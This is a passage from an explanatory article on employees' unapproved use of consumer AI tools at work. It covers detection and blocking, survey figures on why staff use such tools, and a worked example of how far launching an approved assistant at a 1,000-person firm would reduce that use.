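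Only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. Since the detector scans every hour, it would have about a 4% chance of missing such an agent throughout an eight-hour day if each scan were independent. It would still miss agents that run briefly and then disappear. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but blocks nothing, so it would fit well with the NCSC's advice on culture.

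The usual reply to calls for enforcement is that organisations cannot hope to block every AI tool, as David Chismon says in Infosecurity Magazine. The BlackFog survey supports this. Only 54% of security leaders said they could block or restrict unapproved tools, and 32% said they could detect them but not consistently stop them. One of the Australian interviewees said that staff can also photograph the screen.

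Even so, an incomplete block helps, especially where the potential harm is greatest. The sales manager can easily type a short question into a phone, but getting 400 rows of customer data onto it takes effort, and most people in a hurry will not bother. An ordinary company would probably do best to use the technology to stop bulk uploads to personal accounts, show a warning with a link to the approved tool for most other uses, and allow harmless questions.

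### A firm of 1,000 people

A hypothetical firm of 1,000 people has no approved AI tool, and 400 of its staff regularly use consumer AI services for work. The firm then buys an AI assistant for everybody.

In Microsoft's UK survey, 28% of people who used unapproved tools said their company did not provide an approved option, which would be 112 of the 400 at this firm. That percentage includes respondents whose employers already supplied a tool, who had no reason to give that answer. If they made up 52% of respondents, as in the US survey in the Journal of Accountancy, the share among the rest would be 28 ÷ 48, or about 58%. That would be about 230 people at this firm, which is a better estimate for an employer that does not yet provide a tool, though it combines figures from two countries.

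The launch therefore removes the reason that perhaps 230 people gave for using unapproved tools and leaves about 170 with some other reason. Some of the 230 will carry on out of habit, and some of the 170 will switch because the new tool is convenient. Zapier's survey helps identify the reasons that remain, because all of its respondents worked for companies that already paid for AI tools. Respondents could give more than one reason.

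| Stated reason | Share | Does the assistant remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No approved option (Microsoft) | 28% | Yes |
| Used to the tool from personal life (Microsoft) | 41% | Only if the firm buys the same product |
| Prefer their own tool's interface or experience (Boston 25 News) | 53% | Only if the firm buys the same product or a better one |
| Want to keep their AI use private from the employer (Boston 25 News) | 43% | No, and close monitoring could make it worse |
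| Employer's tool is too slow or difficult to get (Boston 25 News) | 39% | Yes, if everyone gets an account automatically |
| Use AI too rarely to need a work account (Boston 25 News) | 35% | Mostly, if everyone gets an account automatically |
| Employer's tools do not fit their needs (Boston 25 News) | 33% | Partly |

The choice of product matters. If most of the 400 already use ChatGPT, a business version of it fits their habits and preferences, while a cheaper assistant they have never heard of does not.

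For staff whose needs the assistant does not meet, the firm needs the quick request process that the NCSC recommended in 2023. Few companies seem to have one that works. Only 2% of the suppliers behind shadow IT go through a security review, according to Vanta data reported by KESQ. A designer who has to wait three months for approval of an image tool will probably use it in the meantime.

Privacy is the hardest reason for unapproved use to remove. Security teams like approved tools because they can see how staff use them, but that visibility puts off staff who want privacy. The firm could tell staff plainly who can read their conversations and in what circumstances, and promise not to use the logs to judge anyone's performance, though some people won't believe it.

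The launch also doesn't remove the customer lists already in 400 personal accounts. The firm has to ask staff to delete them, and the sales manager is much more likely to clear out two years of old chats if there is no penalty for admitting to them.
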